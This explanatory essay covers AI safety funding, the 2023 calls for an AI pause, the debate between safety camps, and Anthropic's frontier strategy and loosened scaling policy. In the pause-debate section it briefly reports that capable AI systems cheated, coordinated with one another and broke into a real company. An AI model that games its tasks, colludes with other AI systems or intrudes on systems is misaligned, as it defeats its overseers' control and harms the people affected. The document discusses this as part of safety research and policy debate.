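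Very few people decide where this money goes. Coefficient usually finds grantees through its own research instead of inviting applications, and Manifund counts 43 grant staff on Coefficient's AI teams. If they commit $1 billion in a year, each will account for about $23 million. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post by a member of Coefficient's staff, says that a new recruit would probably distribute more than $30 million in the first year, and that if the job went unfilled the money would usually sit in an account. A grantmaker with that much to distribute has little time to reconsider a small organisation that a colleague has already rejected.

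### What the largest funder won't pay for

Open Philanthropy's staff recommended grants, but Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, paid for most of them. In 2024 Good Ventures stopped funding many Republican-leaning think tanks, research on whether AI systems could be conscious, and outreach to high school students. It also stopped funding much of the rationalist community, including MIRI and Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong.

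Moskovitz said that controversial grantees took up his time and attention, and that critics could use them to attack everything else the foundation did. He considered these problems more serious than the money spent. He wanted to support fewer things and be willing to defend all of them.

That rule is sensible for one donor among many, but it has much larger effects when the donor provides most of a field's money. An organisation that loses 60% of its budget needs its remaining donors to give two and a half times as much to stay the same size. Those donors may also assume that the largest funder left because the work was poor, when it actually left because defending the work was tiring. The funder also withdrew from Republican-leaning think tanks in the year Donald Trump won back the presidency, when AI safety advocates would soon need allies in his party.

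Other disputes concern political campaigning. The Center for AI Policy, a small group that lobbied the US Congress for binding rules on advanced AI, ran short of money and closed in 2025. Its director, Jason Green-Lowe, complained that the main funders paid many people to study AI policy and too few to persuade lawmakers to act. Funders have a legal reason for this, since American private foundations may not earmark grants for lobbying. They also have a strategic reason, which Karnofsky gave in 2016 when he worried that publicity about AI risk could provoke premature regulation. That worry was less persuasive by 2025, when many safety advocates thought powerful AI could arrive within a few years, leaving little time to regulate it.

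PauseAI US, which organises protests and wants a halt to the training of more powerful AI, has had similar trouble. Its director, Holly Elmore, was an organiser in effective altruism for a decade. According to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, she says Open Philanthropy gave her nonsensical reasons in 2023 for not exploring a pause, and she has since accused it of refusing "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Other effective altruists see an ordinary disagreement about whether protests work and how much safety research people can do inside AI companies. The refusal alone doesn't show who is right, because a funder that honestly expected protests to backfire would also have refused.

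The cost can't have been much of an obstacle. PauseAI US had three staff and planned to spend about $440,000 in 2026, roughly what Coefficient Giving committed every hour that August. Coefficient Giving, the movement's largest funder, gave the group nothing, but not all effective altruists shared its doubts. PauseAI US ranked well in a 2024 EA Forum vote on which charities should share a donation fund, although it narrowly missed the money.

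SFF has been more willing to pay for such work. Tallinn's priorities include speed limits for AI, liability laws and off-switches. But SFF also had trouble in 2026, when Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a funder and provided $29 million of the $63 million in its main round. The company that runs the rounds asked nine outside organisations for their opinions on 30 to 35 disputed proposals, and at first wrongly said that these organisations could veto grants. Its chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, admitted that the process had caused confusion and a backlash from some evaluators, and that the company had not gone ahead with some applications they had recommended.

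The same company says it won't recommend work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen" public debate about AI, or work with people who spread messages advocating violence. The rule on violence is easy to defend, but it is much less clear what counts as inflammatory. A campaigner who believes that AI companies may kill everyone will find it hard to say so without inflaming anyone.

### What Anthropic's stock listing changes

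Anthropic went public in November 2026 at $83 a share, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three sources of charitable money that the listing could release.

Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares, 5% of the total, worth about $70 billion at the listing price, into a new Public Benefit Fund. Because the company owns the fund outright, the fund, unlike a foundation, has no legal duty to pay out a minimum each year or file public tax returns. Anthropic has promised to report on the fund's activities and not to use the shares for political giving.

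About half of Anthropic's employees have joined a scheme in which they pledge shares to charity and the company matches them. Anthropic adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving staff, and one for each pledged by newer staff. TechCrunch estimated that, at $95 a share, employees had pledged about $23 billion and Anthropic would contribute about $53 billion.

The seven founders have each pledged 80% of their own shares, worth another $112 billion at the listing price. But the pledges are voluntary and revocable, according to the company's filing, and the founders have not decided who will get the money or when. They would also keep control of the company after giving the shares away. Sataua (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* that a founder can give away 98% of their shares and still help decide how the founders' controlling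 share votes.

None of this is cash yet. Most employees can't sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November for some of theirs. The totals also change with the share price, which closed at $97.17 on the first day and fell below $83 within a week.

Nobody knows how much of the money will go to AI safety. The Public Benefit Fund may pay people who lose their jobs to AI, and many employees may prefer malaria charities. But even a small part would matter to a field this size. The employees' shares and the company's contribution come to about $66 billion at the listing price. Suppose a tenth of that goes to AI safety, spread over ten years:

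$66 billion × 10% ÷ 10 = $660 million a year

That is more than every funder in the table gave in 2025, and it would come from hundreds or thousands of people instead of one couple. Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting pandemics, argued in December 2025 that if a lot of money is on its way to the charities you support, your own donation is worth more now than later. He also pointed out that even if the AI industry collapsed, charities would not have to return this money as they did FTX's, because the employees earned their shares honestly.

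New grant-making bodies are competing to advise these donors. Oliver Habryka of LessWrong announced Lightcone Commons in July 2026. Donors pool their money in a shared round, and evaluators, including Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Scott Alexander, recommend how to divide it. Lightcone Commons expected to grant about $45 million in its first round. Moskovitz promised about $5 million of that, two years after Good Ventures stopped funding the organisation behind Lightcone Commons. In August EA Funds replaced the Long-Term Future Fund with a Transformative AI Fund. In September the German investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million over three to seven years to a fund of his own. Coefficient Giving is also seeking outside donors who can give more than $250,000 a year.

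### Whether Anthropic's money will soften criticism of Anthropic

AI safety charities that depend on Anthropic's shareholders may become reluctant to criticise the company. A charity might delay a harsh report about Anthropic even if the company's employees never demanded silence. Transformer, which gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, quotes a commenter who expects donors in the industry to be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". Transformer also considers PauseAI and MIRI unlikely to get much from these donors. Sarah Wolfolds, who studies non-profits at Cornell University, says in The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* that charities tend to change their programmes to suit whoever has money.

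The conflict is most serious for organisations that check Anthropic's safety claims. Anthropic's policy says these reviewers should have no financial interest in the company. But Karnofsky, who now works there and led the writing of the policy, has acknowledged that Anthropic's employees could become major donors to the kinds of non-profits that might review it. A reviewer could therefore turn down money from Anthropic and still depend on donations from its staff.

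METR has already faced an accusation of this kind. In September 2026 a Substack writer, Kevin Bass, claimed that Moskovitz's shares in Anthropic ultimately helped pay for METR's work. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* repeated the claim without checking it. Moskovitz replied that the shares are entirely in his foundation and bring him no personal benefit, and Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, said the shares had not gone to Coefficient. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, although they give it free use of their models. Even if Moskovitz gains nothing personally, a foundation that holds Anthropic shares has more to give away when Anthropic does well.

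Some funders have tried to remove this conflict of interest. Coefficient Giving said in October that when it and Good Ventures invest in AI or biosecurity companies, they will normally donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that their AI policy grants don't depend on those companies' success. The Astralis Foundation accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees. Astralis is therefore free to support Anthropic's critics, but it doesn't take unsolicited requests. It also expected to give only about $100 million in 2026, a tenth of Coefficient's total.

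There is also evidence that shareholders in AI companies can pay for criticism. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021 and has since spent heavily on efforts to restrict AI. Yudkowsky and Soares, who want to stop companies like Anthropic from building superintelligence, help decide where Lightcone Commons sends its donors' money. An Anthropic employee worried about the company could give through them.

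So far the criticism has become harsher. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, Nolan (2026) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, as saying that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is "the most likely company to get everyone killed". More than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters on the day its shares began trading. One speaker, Jacob Coxon, had resigned from the company in September over safety. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, Coxon has pledged to donate his shares. But these critics spoke out before most employees could donate anything. From spring 2027, when those employees start choosing whom to support, charities will face more pressure to keep quiet.

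## The call for a pause in 2023 and the two camps that followed

Before 2023, AI safety advocates rarely proposed the kind of pause that PauseAI US campaigns for. They tried to make powerful AI safe, and many avoided speeding it up, but most thought trying to slow it down would be futile or backfire.

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, collected the reasons for not trying to slow AI down and argued against them in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). Scott Alexander had summarised three of these reasons. American advocates would mostly slow down American companies, and probably the more careful ones, so someone more reckless would build powerful AI first. Preventing that would take worldwide coordination, which looked hopeless. Campaigning against AI research would also antagonise AI researchers, many of whom were friends of the safety community and might otherwise listen to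 it.

Grace complained that people judged attempts to slow AI by a different standard from attempts to design a safe one. Some had spent a decade and a half trying to design a godlike, perfectly good machine, yet thought it delusional to try to stop others from building a dangerous one. She did not claim that any particular attempt to slow AI would work.

She also argued that people don't build every profitable technology. The US drug regulator banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed 500,000 people a year. Hardly anyone tries to clone humans, and many countries reached that position without an explicit agreement. These examples show that societies can hold back a valuable technology. But few involve a technology that governments expect to decide which country dominates the others, as many people expect AI to do.

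Grace thought it was wrong to call such campaigning a betrayal of AI researchers, because they don't want to destroy the world either. In surveys, the median machine learning researcher gave a 5–10% chance that AI would destroy humanity. She accepted that companies might punish advocates for pushing, but said this would be evidence of the companies' power rather than of the advocates' disloyalty.

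### When racing makes sense

Grace answered the fear of losing a race with some simple game theory. Two players each decide whether to build a weapon, which costs one unit. A player who builds alone takes the other's ten units. She then added a chance that building destroys everything, in which case both players lose ten units, plus the one unit if they built. Your payoffs are:

| Chance that building destroys everything | Only you build | Neither builds | Both build | Only your rival builds |
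|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | +9 | 0 | −1 | −10 |
| 50% | −1 | 0 | −6 | −10 |
| 100% | −11 | 0 | −11 | −10 |

At 0% this is an ordinary arms race, and each side does best to build regardless of whether its rival does. At 100% each side does best never to build. At 50% each side does best to copy its rival, because building is better if the rival builds (−6 instead of −10) and worse if the rival doesn't (−1 instead of 0).

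Under the same payoffs, if *p* is the chance of destruction, building alone is worth 9 − 20*p*, so it is worthwhile only when *p* is below 45%. If your rival is building, you get −1 − 10*p* by joining in and −10 by staying out, so building is the better choice whenever *p* is below 90%.

Grace made these payoffs up, and human extinction is surely far worse than ten times the cost of building an AI. If extinction instead means a loss of 100 units for each player, building alone makes sense only if the risk is below about 8%. But a player whose rival is building should still build at any risk below 90%, because the rival has already created the danger. In this model, both players have a strong reason to stop together but little reason to stop alone.

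In a more detailed model, players divide their effort between safety and capabilities, and half of your safety work also helps your rival. Grace tried a case that seemed to favor racing, in which unaligned AI had only a 7% chance of causing doom, and the rival ignored safety and was more likely to misuse a victory. You still did best by working entirely on safety and giving up any chance of winning, because making the rival's AI half safe was worth more than beating them. That result depends on the rival using your research. Grace said her models probably weren't very good, but thought they were better than the intuition that a dangerous race is always worth winning.

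### Three appeals in 2023

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month, for at least six months. The pause was to be public, verifiable and binding on every key developer, and governments were to impose one if the companies did not act quickly. Developers and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, which outsiders would audit. OpenAI had recently suggested that developers might at some point need to limit the computing power they used, and the letter argued that this point had come.

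The open letter had 27,565 signatures by 5 May. Those who signed included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Jaan Tallinn and Nate Soares. A few DeepMind researchers signed, but the list of prominent signatories included nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic. No leading company announced a pause.

Yudkowsky did not sign either. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, an article for TIME, Yudkowsky (2023) wrote that a six-month pause would be better than nothing but that the letter asked for too little. He thought it could easily take 30 years to make superhuman AI safe. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies, and a limit on computing power that would fall as algorithms improved. Governments would shut down the big computing clusters and track every GPU sold. He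 wrote that if a country outside the agreement built a cluster, they should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", and that nuclear powers should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs.

An EA Forum discussion of the article, also titled *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough*, was largely about that sentence. One reader thought a prominent member of the community was proposing war on the basis of a crude expected value calculation. Others replied that any serious treaty needs enforcement, and that diplomacy and sanctions would come first. One pointed out that Israel had bombed an unfinished reactor in Iraq in 1981 and a suspected nuclear site in Syria in 2007 without starting a war, but another noted that neither country had nuclear weapons. The plan can look sensible to someone who puts the risk from AI at 99% but, as one commenter said, "absolutely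 insane" to someone who puts it below 20%.

Readers also worried that the article would alienate the public. One tested this by showing it to four friends who did not work on AI and were not effective altruists. The first couldn't see why an AI would want to kill everyone but still favoured a drastic slowdown because experts took the danger seriously. The second found the article overwrought but wanted safeguards. The sample was small, but Grace had also found strangers easy to convince, including a driver in Santiago and a make-up artist.

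The shortest of the three texts had the most powerful supporters. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a single sentence that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei signed, as did Hinton and Bengio, though Meta's leaders did not. The statement made the danger much harder to dismiss as a fringe concern, but it included no demands, so executives could sign it and keep building AI.

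### Did the letter distract from present harms?

The letter's first footnote cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and a colleague. The four responded angrily through Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). DAIR (2023) accused the signatories of promoting fear and hype about imaginary "powerful digital minds" while companies exploited workers, took other people's data, spread synthetic media and concentrated power. It blamed longtermism, which it called a dangerous ideology that ignored the harm AI was already doing. It wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and model designs, and making them responsible for what their products did.

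According to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell also complained that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4, and that the letter served the interests of the Future of Life Institute's supporters. The Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute.

DAIR went too far when it claimed that the letter addressed none of the existing harms. The signatories asked for watermarks on synthetic media, which DAIR also supported, and for companies to be liable for harm their AI caused. But the pause itself would not have helped a worker or artist whom AI was already harming. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) confirmed that companies could keep using any system already on the market.

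Whether fear of extinction draws attention away from other harms is partly an empirical question. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi in which people who read about existential risk became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about current harms. This is good evidence that the public can worry about both, but weaker evidence about funders and legislators, who have limited money and time.

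Swoboda, Uuk, Lauwaert and colleagues examined the argument's logic in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025). In one version, talk of extinction attracts money to AI and so makes present harms worse. They gave a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the investment, which then made people more worried about extinction. They accepted that such talk can distract people if it concerns only imaginary future systems and plays down the harm AI does now.

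The two groups of researchers mostly work apart. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analysed 6,442 conference papers published from 2020 to 2025 and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics. The separation may be less complete than that suggests, since about half of the researchers in their network had published work using terms from both fields. They also found that the best-connected 1% of researchers lay on 58% of the shortest paths between the two groups. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 53%, so most of that concentration has little to do with the divide.

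*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) classified 95.4% of 3,555 papers as "disengaged" from the tensions between AI ethics and AI safety. The paper describes disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but its method can't detect a refusal. A language model scored how much each paper discussed and combined the two fields, so a paper on a narrow technical problem counts as disengaged even if its author has no objection to the other field. Open hostility was rare, appearing in 1.48% of ethics papers and 0.34% of safety papers, which suggests that most researchers on both sides ignored the quarrel of 2023.

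### The debate on the EA Forum

In September 2023 the EA Forum hosted a debate among AI safety advocates about whether to support a pause. Nora Belrose, an interpretability researcher at EleutherAI, argued in "AI Pause Will Likely Backfire" that a pause would increase the danger in three ways. Alignment researchers would be stuck testing their ideas on models no better than GPT-4. It would create the kind of overhang that Christiano had warned about, so AI might advance suddenly when the pause ended. And research would move underground or to countries with looser rules. Belrose was also more optimistic about alignment than most participants, partly because researchers can inspect and adjust every number inside a neural network, which nobody can do with a human brain.

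Events since then partly support her first point. The cheating and coordination that alarmed Christiano in 2026 appeared in systems far more capable than GPT-4, and researchers could not have studied that behavior if development had stopped in 2023. But those systems also broke into a real company. Her third point is a strong objection to a purely American pause, but it applies less to the worldwide pause that advocates such as Holly Elmore wanted.

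Elmore, the director of PauseAI US, focused on how to win a pause. PauseAI, which Joep Meindertsma had founded in the Netherlands that year, organises ordinary citizens. In "The Case for AI Advocacy to the Public", Elmore wrote that the safety community had relied on an "inside game" of advising companies and officials and had neglected the "outside game" of protests and public pressure. The two can help each other, because an official who wants a modest rule has an easier time when protesters are demanding a stricter one. The message also had an audience, since 61% of Americans said AI threatened humanity's future in a poll that the Center for AI Safety cited in May 2023.

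Richard Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI, worried about how this kind of campaigning would change the community. It had prided itself on following arguments even to the conclusion that its members were wrong. A campaign needs a simple message and people who will keep repeating it, so members with doubts may keep quiet or leave. The worry was reasonable. Two years later, a supporter of a ban wrote on LessWrong that the forum's truth-seeking norms were not always the most likely to keep people alive, and that "sometimes you have to shame people."

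Campaigners can answer that if experts who understand the danger leave public debate to others, voters will hear from companies with products to sell and from whoever is most willing to exaggerate. But this is a reason for some people to campaign, and they don't have to be researchers. Grace had made a similar point in 2022 when she asked why people kept discussing what "we" should do, as though only the AI safety community could act.

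### Whether responsible scaling policies were a pause or a substitute

Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy (RSP) in the same month as the Forum debate. In an RSP, a company sets out levels of danger its models might reach and the safeguards it must have in place to continue development if they do. For example, a company might promise that if one of its models could help an amateur make a biological weapon, the company would not train a more powerful one until its security could stop thieves from copying that model.

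Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, called RSPs "pauses done right" in the title of a post that October. The Future of Life Institute's letter called for a six-month pause, which might be far too short or come years before it was needed. An RSP instead specifies the condition that triggers a pause and the safeguards that end it. It is also easier for people who doubt the danger to accept, since a company that expects its models to stay harmless loses nothing by promising to stop if they don't.

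Karnofsky said in "We're Not Ready" that he would have the whole world pause if the decision were his. But it wasn't, and he thought RSPs could win support from people who disagreed about the risk. Christiano believed that good RSPs throughout the industry could greatly reduce the risk, and that an effective global pause would reduce it further. Both wanted governments to turn the best parts of RSPs into law, and saw the policies as a way to work out what such a law should require.

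Critics feared that companies would use RSPs to argue that no law was necessary. Siméon Campos, who runs the French non-profit SaferAI, called them "risk management done wrong". In other dangerous industries, regulators decide how much risk is acceptable and make companies show that they are below that level. AI companies were choosing their own danger levels, often in vague terms, and testing their own models. Critics also objected to the word "responsible" in the name, because it implied that scaling was the responsible choice and that people who wanted to stop were extreme.

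The two sides could have agreed on a law that required a pause at a set level of danger. Without such a law, a company could rewrite its promise when keeping it became expensive, and in 2026 Anthropic weakened its commitment to pause. That change supports the critics' distrust of voluntary promises, but it doesn't refute the idea of tying a pause to what models can do.

### Tegmark's two camps

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and president of the Future of Life Institute, thought people who worry about AI had split into two camps. In his October LessWrong post *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, Tegmark (2025) wrote that Camp A thinks superintelligence is inevitable and wants a company or country it trusts to build it first, while Camp B thinks nobody should race to build it. He wrote that Camp A tends to favour voluntary commitments. Camp B wants binding standards like those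 for medicines, which companies can't sell until independent experts have approved them.

Members of both camps had signed the extinction statement in 2023. The Future of Life Institute later organised a statement meant to separate them. Its signatories wanted a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. They included Hinton, Bengio, Wozniak, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist. Tegmark offered the statement to the heads of all the leading American AI companies, and none signed.

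Tegmark thought that people who worked for AI companies could belong to either camp. An employee of one leading company had told him that he would sign if he didn't fear for his career. Tegmark invited such people to promise to sign if, say, ten colleagues did the same, so that nobody would have to go first.

A commenter who evidently worked at OpenAI said that nobody there should feel intimidated, but that he wouldn't sign because he disagreed with the statement. He objected that there was no agreed definition of superintelligence, or of how working on it differed from working on AI in general. He also expected a prohibition to drive companies or countries to develop AI in secret, which he thought would be terrible for safety. Tegmark responded to the complaint about definitions by arguing that experts can settle the wording of a law once there is political will to pass it. Many laws do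 begin that way, but his argument doesn't address the risk of secret development, which depends on whether inspectors could detect a hidden project.

Another commenter, who had signed in 2023, accepted the condition about safety but not the one about public support. He pointed out that many people had opposed smallpox vaccination and seat belts. The comparison is imperfect, because a person who refuses a vaccine bears some of the risk, whereas superintelligence would affect people who never agreed to it. The statement also didn't require a referendum, and elected governments could judge public support as they do on other issues.

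A reader who leaned towards Camp A thought its opponents had no realistic political plan. He wanted to know how governments would agree on a treaty broader than any that exists while Russia was at war in Europe and China was threatening Taiwan. He would have taken Yudkowsky more seriously had *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* proposed something closer to existing nuclear arms agreements.

Others objected to the division itself. Tegmark's Camp B included both people who want superintelligence never to exist and people who want to wait until it is safe. Several commenters thought this grouping was right for now, because both need the race to stop first. PauseAI and Stop AI, for example, both want a moratorium but disagree about what should follow it. Another commenter proposed a third group, for people who are deeply unsure whether anyone can stop the race or align superintelligence while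 it continues, and who want both efforts to get enough resources. One critic dismissed this middle position as "fake", because he thought most people who claimed to hold it were really helping companies to race.

That is unfair to some prominent people. Karnofsky wrote that he would pause the world if he could, and then went to work at Anthropic. Christiano has joined OpenAI's board and thinks developers should probably slow down. By September 2026 Amodei, who didn't sign Tegmark's statement, was calling for companies to coordinate on the pace of AI. All three work with companies in the race while doubting that it should continue at its present speed, so what would make them stop matters more than which camp they belong to.

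In March 2026 protesters put that question to the companies. They asked for a conditional mutual pause, in which each company would promise to stop if the others did too. This suits the situation in Grace's game where each player should copy the other. A company that makes such a promise loses nothing while its rivals keep building, so it can't refuse on the grounds that they would overtake it. But for the same reason, a company that expected a rival to refuse could make the promise without expecting to have to stop. Each company would also need a way to check that its rivals had stopped, including those in China.

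Someone attacked Altman's home in April 2026, and groups that campaign for a pause condemned the attack. Grace had observed in 2022 that talk of slowing AI made people think of sabotage or terrorism, which discouraged them from considering ordinary measures such as lobbying. Yudkowsky's article had made that association harder to dispel, although he was proposing that governments enforce an international agreement and did not endorse private violence. One of his defenders on the EA Forum had warned readers in 2023 not to treat the article as an excuse for other extreme ideas. Campaigners also have a practical reason to reject violence, since attacking an executive doesn't stop a company from training its next model and may reduce the public support that a pause would need.

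## Anthropic and the case for a safety-minded company at the frontier

Anthropic has closer ties to people who fear a catastrophe from AI than the other companies that protesters asked to stop in March 2026. Dario Amodei founded it in 2021 with six former colleagues from OpenAI. Jaan Tallinn led its funding round that May, which raised $124 million according to *Two Anthropics*, a blog post about the company's strategy. Dustin Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried also invested early. Tallinn has defended his investment by saying that well-known AI founders have no trouble raising money, so Anthropic would have found it elsewhere. If he is right, his investment did little harm or good, apart from earning profits that he could spend on AI safety.

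Anthropic's leaders have since kept their distance from effective altruism, although the company employs Karnofsky and Carlsmith. The distance is convenient for a company that sells to businesses and governments, and it is weak evidence of whether its leaders still accept the arguments that attracted those early investors.

According to *Anthropic Said Mythos Is "Too Dangerous to Release"*, a hostile blog post, Amodei told a Fortune conference in July 2023 that the founders left OpenAI because they shared two convictions. They believed that more computing power would keep making models better and that this alone would not give the models good values. This differs from the common account that they left because OpenAI was reckless. If Amodei's account is right, the founders always meant to build bigger models.

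### The argument for another frontier company

Anthropic's case for existing has three premises:

1. Powerful AI is coming whether or not careful people build it.
2. Researchers need the most capable models in order to learn how to make such models safe.
3. A careful company near the front can set standards that rivals copy and lawmakers adopt.

Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* said the company might prefer the transition to take centuries, but it had to prepare for the outcomes it expected.

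The claim that powerful AI is coming anyway depends on how much later it would have come without Anthropic. If rivals reach each new level of ability at about the same time, the company hardly affects the date. Amodei supplied some evidence on this in an October 2026 reply to Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, which Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that Anthropic had models of its Mythos class in February but did not release them generally until June, which probably gave up much of a lead of several months. Without Anthropic, such models might have arrived several months later, though Anthropic's staff would presumably have sped up some other company instead. Even a few months would matter to someone who expects superintelligence in 2027.

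The critic who relayed Amodei's reasons for leaving OpenAI thinks the talk of inevitability is false for another reason. The US government decides which countries can buy the best chips, so it could have prevented a model like Mythos. This is a good argument that governments could stop AI development, but it doesn't show that Anthropic could have, because OpenAI and Google had the chips too.

The claim that safety researchers need frontier models has better support, since some of the most worrying behaviour has appeared only in very capable systems. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* also compares supervising a more capable AI to a novice trying to spot a chess grandmaster's bad moves. It is hard to study that kind of supervision without a very capable model. The claim would look weaker if outsiders kept making the important discoveries. METR's researchers studied Anthropic's unreleased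 models for eleven weeks without training any of their own, but they could do so only because Anthropic had built the models and given them access.

"Race to the top" is Amodei's term for the idea that a careful company can improve its rivals. The best evidence for it comes from Williams and Freund. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026) reports that after Anthropic published its responsible scaling policy, 11 other companies adopted similar documents, which became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. But Amodei's own letter contains evidence against it. He says Anthropic's filters against biological weapons are so strict that biologists joke about them, and that competitors sometimes win customers by advertising looser ones. Rivals seem more willing to copy a policy document than a safeguard that loses sales.

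The evidence on legislation is also mixed. Amodei says Anthropic played a key role in California's SB 53 and argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. But in September 2026 a draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress leaked, and critics objected that it would override too much state law. Anthropic's head of federal affairs conceded the draft could be improved, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

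Even if all three premises are true, Anthropic could still do more harm than good. Imagine that its existence creates a 40% chance that a careful company, and not a careless one, is the first to build superintelligence, and that this would cut the risk of catastrophe by five percentage points:

40% × 5 points = 2 points

Anthropic makes the world safer only if it reduces risk by more than any risk it adds by making other AI developers hurry. Nobody has measured either amount, which is why well-informed people can disagree about whether the company should exist.

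### Whether Anthropic promised not to push the frontier

For several years, some people in AI safety supported Anthropic because they believed it would stay slightly behind the most advanced AI developers. They expected it to study models close to the best ones without building better ones, so that its research would not speed up the race.

Carlsmith, who looked into the matter briefly before joining Anthropic, notes that the company's public statements suggested it was reluctant to push the frontier, and that it took costly steps to avoid doing so. For example, it trained the first version of Claude in 2022 but did not release it until March 2023, after ChatGPT had already set off the rush to launch chatbots.

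The evidence for an actual promise is much weaker, and is mainly what people remember from private conversations. Critics say that Anthropic's leaders told early investors and job candidates that the company would not advance the frontier, or would release only second-best models. Carlsmith thinks there is at least some evidence that investors got this impression. Many Anthropic employees deny that the company broke a promise.

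Anthropic now pushes the frontier as a matter of strategy, whatever its leaders said in the past. In March 2024 it launched Claude 3 Opus and announced that the model beat its competitors on most common tests. Two years later, according to Amodei, the company was months ahead.

Carlsmith distinguishes breaking a promise from deciding to do something after being sincerely reluctant to do it. He would count a broken promise against Anthropic when judging its other commitments, and he thinks the company may well have gained credibility from seeming reluctant. The distinction is fair for judging the founders' honesty, but an investor or employee who relied on their reluctance lost the same thing in both cases.

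In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic recalls raising the matter with Anthropic's staff many times and nearly always getting the same answer. They told him that any talk about the frontier had been vague, but that the responsible scaling policy was an explicit commitment and he should hold the company to it. More than a dozen times, employees told him the policy bound them to a mast, like Ulysses, who had himself tied up so that he could not steer towards the Sirens.

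### How Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause

In the 2023 policy, Anthropic called its levels of danger and safeguards AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Its promise to pause always had exceptions, and they grew:

| Version | When Anthropic would pause or delay | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Its safeguards are inadequate for the model's abilities | An "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor close to causing a global catastrophe |
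| 2.0 (October 2024) | The same | A rival has passed the same danger level, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | It has a significant lead, or all its close rivals have strong safeguards, and its own fall short | Every other situation |

The policy did change Anthropic's behavior. In May 2025 the company adopted its ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer make a good enough case that its models wouldn't help novices produce chemical or biological weapons. Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) credits the policy with making the models much harder to trick into helping. Many departments had to cooperate, and he doubts they would have done so without a published goal, but he is unsure whether that goal deserved so much of their effort.

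The next level would have been far harder. Most people thought it required security that could stop thieves backed by a foreign government. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that their models would need such security within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build it that fast without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar.

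Anthropic instead rewrote the policy, with Karnofsky leading the work. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates what the company will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic keeps its ASL-3 safeguards regardless of what rivals do, but security against foreign governments is now only a recommendation for the industry. The company also promises to report on its models' risks every three to six months and to publish a list of safety goals, which it says are not "hard commitments".

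Anthropic's main reason is that the danger depends on what every developer does. If one company pauses and the others don't, those with the weakest safeguards set the pace, and the careful company loses its chance to do useful research. An Anthropic executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

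Karnofsky had two further reasons. He thought the old policy gave staff an incentive to conclude that a model was safe, because admitting otherwise could trigger a pause. He also expected a long period in which nobody could show that a model was safe or convince the public that it was dangerous. Nine months after Anthropic adopted the ASL-3 safeguards, and despite an expensive randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the danger they guarded against was high. If Anthropic had stopped development on the strength of that evidence, he thought, most people would have accused it of raising a false alarm. He could imagine cases where stopping unilaterally would be the best way to warn people, but did not want to commit to it in advance.

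A commenter who had heard the mast comparison from Anthropic's staff replied that nobody has committed to pausing if they can change the commitment whenever they like. Another said people had made career decisions because of the commitment. Karnofsky thought there was probably some truth in this, but he was surprised by how few specific examples he had seen of who had promised what to whom. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

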